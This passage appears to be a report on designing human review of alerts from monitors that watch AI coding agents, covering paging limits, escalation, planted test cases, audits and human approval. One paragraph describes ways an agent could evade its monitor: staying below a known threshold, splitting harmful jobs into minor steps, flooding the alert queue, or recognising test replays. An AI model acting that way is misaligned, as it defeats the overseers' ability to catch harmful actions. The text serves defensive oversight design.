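Pages need the tightest limit. At two incidents per 12-hour shift, a team on call around the clock can handle four a day. If two of the ten dangerous actions warrant a page and the monitor catches both, it can send only two false pages a day, or one for every 500,000 harmless actions. This limit is slightly too strict, since a false page rarely takes the six hours allotted to each incident, but few monitors could come close to meeting it.

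Pausing the agent often works better than making the monitor more accurate, because the alert can then wait until morning. The company should page someone only for cases that a pause doesn't contain, such as stolen passwords that someone could already be using or the same problem in several agents.

The industrial guides also suggest that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. For a set of 40 alerts, that would mean two in the top tier. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that a larger share of high-priority alarms means either that the plant is very unsafe or that the priorities are wrong. A company could check its alert tiers the same way, but it shouldn't downgrade serious alerts just to meet the percentages.

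### Owners, backups and dismissals

Every alert that needs an answer should go to one named person, and then to a second if the first doesn't respond in time. Google typically allows five minutes to respond to alerts for its most urgent services and 30 for less urgent ones. The limit for an agent alert should depend on how much time is left to act. If damage will spread within 30 minutes and two people each have ten minutes to answer, the second may have only ten minutes left to stop it. For the most severe alerts, the last step should be to pause the agent automatically, so that it stops even if nobody responds.

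Who should own an alert depends on what is unclear. The user knows whether the agent was supposed to delete the remote branches, but also wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work. The user could therefore supply the missing facts, while someone outside the project decides about severe alerts. OpenAI instead tells outside developers to show the problem to the user or operator responsible for the task, probably because nobody at OpenAI knows what the task was meant to achieve.

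OpenAI also tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically, whereas Claude Code lets the agent continue after a block. The difference makes sense because OpenAI's monitor may act after the damage is done, and a retry could repeat it, while Claude Code's gate blocks the action before it runs. A company that uses both kinds of monitor should allow automatic retries only after the gate blocks an action.

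Monitors should group repeated alerts into one item. Google aims for one alert per incident. In one attack that Yang and colleagues traced, a single compromised server set off 1,069 alerts about login attempts, plus others for scanning and password guessing. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules with no limit on repeated alerts caused significantly more work for security analysts, as did rules that didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

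Grouping alerts can also hide a new problem. Google warns that when the same alert goes off for the fourth time in a week, an engineer will be tempted to blame the outside system that caused the first three. An agent monitor could group alerts by agent and target, and open a new item whenever the agent tries a different target or a more harmful action.

The alert should contain what the reviewer would otherwise have to look up:

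- what the user asked for, and what the action would do in plain language
- whether the action ran, and whether the agent is still working
- what someone can still undo, and by when
- how often alerts with a similar score have been true

People in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues caught more unsafe requests when the prompt gave them such facts, but they took about twice as long to decide. A company that adds such facts to its alerts should measure again how many alerts its reviewers can handle, because 40 a day may no longer be realistic.

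The company must also decide who may dismiss an alert. One reviewer can close an item in the daily queue, but dismissing a severe alert should require two people, including one outside the team that runs the agent. The reviewer should record whether the monitor made a mistake or correctly detected something the user had allowed, because a mistake calls for a better monitor, while an allowed action may call for a narrow permission. Without that record, engineers might raise the threshold for every agent because one team's permitted branch deletions often trigger alerts.

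A reviewer's decision also has to take effect. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. The company should test this by rejecting a harmless trial action and checking that the agent can't carry it out.

### Test cases, rotation and audits

Airports test security officers with threat image projection, software that adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The officer learns immediately whether the suspicious item was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common and gives officers feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

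Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport. The software added a test image to 2.9% of bags. Officers who did better on the test images were also better at finding real prohibited items that testers carried to the checkpoint. When an officer's hit rate on the test images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high. Planted cases can therefore give some measure of how well officers find real items, although the study did not test whether they make officers better at the job.

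A rough ranking of officers took about 100 cases each, while a ranking precise enough for decisions about individuals took between 357 and 728. If the company plants four cases a day among its 40 alerts, each of its two reviewers gets two, so a rough comparison would take ten weeks and a precise one 9 to 17 months. The team's combined catch rate is useful much sooner. After a month with about 80 cases, a measured rate of 80% would be accurate to within about nine percentage points.

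Planted cases make danger artificially common. Four of them raise the share of alerts that are true from 17% to 25%, so reviewers may catch more than they would without them. This helps as long as the company keeps planting cases, but the catch rate is weak evidence of what reviewers would do if it stopped. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which officers thought about a third of the test images looked unrealistic. At the airport they studied themselves, scores rose over four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from officers remembering the images.

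Reviewing four planted cases a day also takes 48 minutes, a tenth of the team's capacity. In this example they just fit alongside the 36 real alerts, but if real alerts already filled the day, the team would have to drop the lowest-scoring ones. Planting cases may not improve detection either, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it worked no better than having two people read each case. The strongest reason to plant them is to measure how many dangerous actions reviewers miss, which the team can't learn from the ordinary queue.

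Scoring reviewers can also harm their work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may aim for the score and neglect the job. They suggest responding to a missed case with a break, a change of task or more training. That seems wiser than a penalty, especially as one missed case is very weak evidence of how well someone works.

Evidence from airports gives some support for rotating reviewers. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which officers' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Officers at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes for one trajectory would finish only one in that time, so blocks of an hour or two are more practical. No study has found the best block length for this work.

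People on call can also have too little to do. Google puts its engineers on call at least once or twice a quarter and runs drills where they practise handling failures. An agent company could let a trusted employee direct an agent to attempt a harmless version of a forbidden action. Unlike a planted transcript, this would test the whole escalation route, including the page, the backup and the pause.

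People would have to read an impractical number of unflagged actions here to estimate what the monitor misses. Each day, about 1.4 dangerous actions are among the 999,500 that the monitor does not flag, or roughly one in 700,000. A person who read ten a day would find a dangerous one about every 190 years. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 is dangerous, the company would have to review about 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions and find no dangerous ones.

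Software therefore has to do most of this search. A slower and more capable model can read a large random sample, and people can read what it flags. The estimate is only as good as that model, so the model should differ from the everyday monitor. The sample should include every kind of traffic, because an audit can also reveal a system that nobody monitors.

Rechecking dismissed alerts is a much better use of people's time. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 16% of the six true alerts a day, about one dismissed alert in 31 is a real danger. Rereading five dismissed alerts each day would take an hour and turn up a mistake roughly once a week. The second reader should not see the first decision, for the same reason that analysts should not see an AI's verdict before checking what it passed.

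### Where the hospital comparison fails

Unlike a hospital patient, an agent could try to evade its monitor by staying just below a threshold it knows, or by splitting one harmful job into steps that each look minor. An attacker could also fill the queue with harmless alerts before the real attack. The company should limit how many places in the queue one agent's alerts can take, keep some sampling unpredictable, and prevent agents from reading or changing the monitor's settings. It should also repeat its tests whenever it changes the agent's model, since error rates measured on the old model may no longer apply.

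The biggest advantage agent companies have over hospitals is that they can pause an agent, which hospitals can't do with a patient. But an agent that stops halfway through changing a database could leave it unusable, and OpenAI provides no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped. Companies should design long tasks with safe stopping points, or staff will have a good reason to resist pauses.

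A company can also replay an agent's run by restarting it from the same point in a test environment, applying a different threshold and seeing what the agent does after a block. Hospitals can't learn from stored readings how a patient would have fared with a different alarm limit. The agent may behave differently the second time or recognise that it is in a test, so the company should run each replay several times.

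Dangerous actions may also be far rarer than medical emergencies. In the hospital studies of bedside monitors, staff needed to act on between under 1% and 36% of alarms. In the earlier example of a simple agent monitor, only 0.2% of alerts were true. Hospital results could overstate how well reviewers would handle such a queue. With the stricter threshold, 17% of alerts are true, which is well within the hospital range.

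Software can also replace more of the human response at agent companies than in hospitals. A bedside monitor can call a nurse but usually can't treat the patient, whereas a classifier can block a command and so prevent the harm entirely. Agent companies therefore need people mainly for cases the classifier can't assess or block.

### Human approval of high-stakes actions

The case for automating approval is that it can be faster and more accurate than human review. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, and it can check a million actions a day. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that systems of many agents can overload human oversight before anyone can intervene. If a company requires human approval for everything, people may end up clicking "approve" without checking.

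The argument for keeping human reviewers is that classifiers make mistakes. Claude Code's classifier missed most dangerous actions when requests were ambiguous, whereas a person can ask what the user meant. Two AI models may also miss the same problems, particularly if one company trained both. OpenAI advises human approval for consequential actions even when its monitor is running. Jarmak recommends giving agents more authority one kind of action at a time, while always keeping a minimum level of human approval.

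Mitchell and colleagues add that people who stop practising a task become less able to oversee it. They argue that better-trained AI won't make oversight unnecessary, because training often relies on human approval. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for sounding confident. This is a reason to keep some skilled reviewers and not to treat routine approvals as evidence that an action was safe.

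The disagreement is smallest for actions that are rare, severe and irreversible, because a person can check them after the classifier allows them. Suppose there are 20 such actions a day, each takes five minutes to review, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reviewers would spend 100 minutes a day looking for a dangerous action that occurs about once every 50 days.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the classifier's misses people catch. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. At that rate, people would prevent one disaster every 1,000 working days, which would take them about 1,670 hours. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers who saw the clearest prompts refused 76% of unsafe requests. At that rate, preventing a disaster would take about 110 hours. Preventing the loss of a company's customer records could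 be worth even 1,670 hours, but preventing a mistake that one person could repair in a day would not be worth 110.

A company can find out which estimate is closer by planting dangerous requests among those 20 daily approvals. Ten planted requests would be enough for a first answer, since people would catch none or one at the lower rate and seven or eight at the higher rate.
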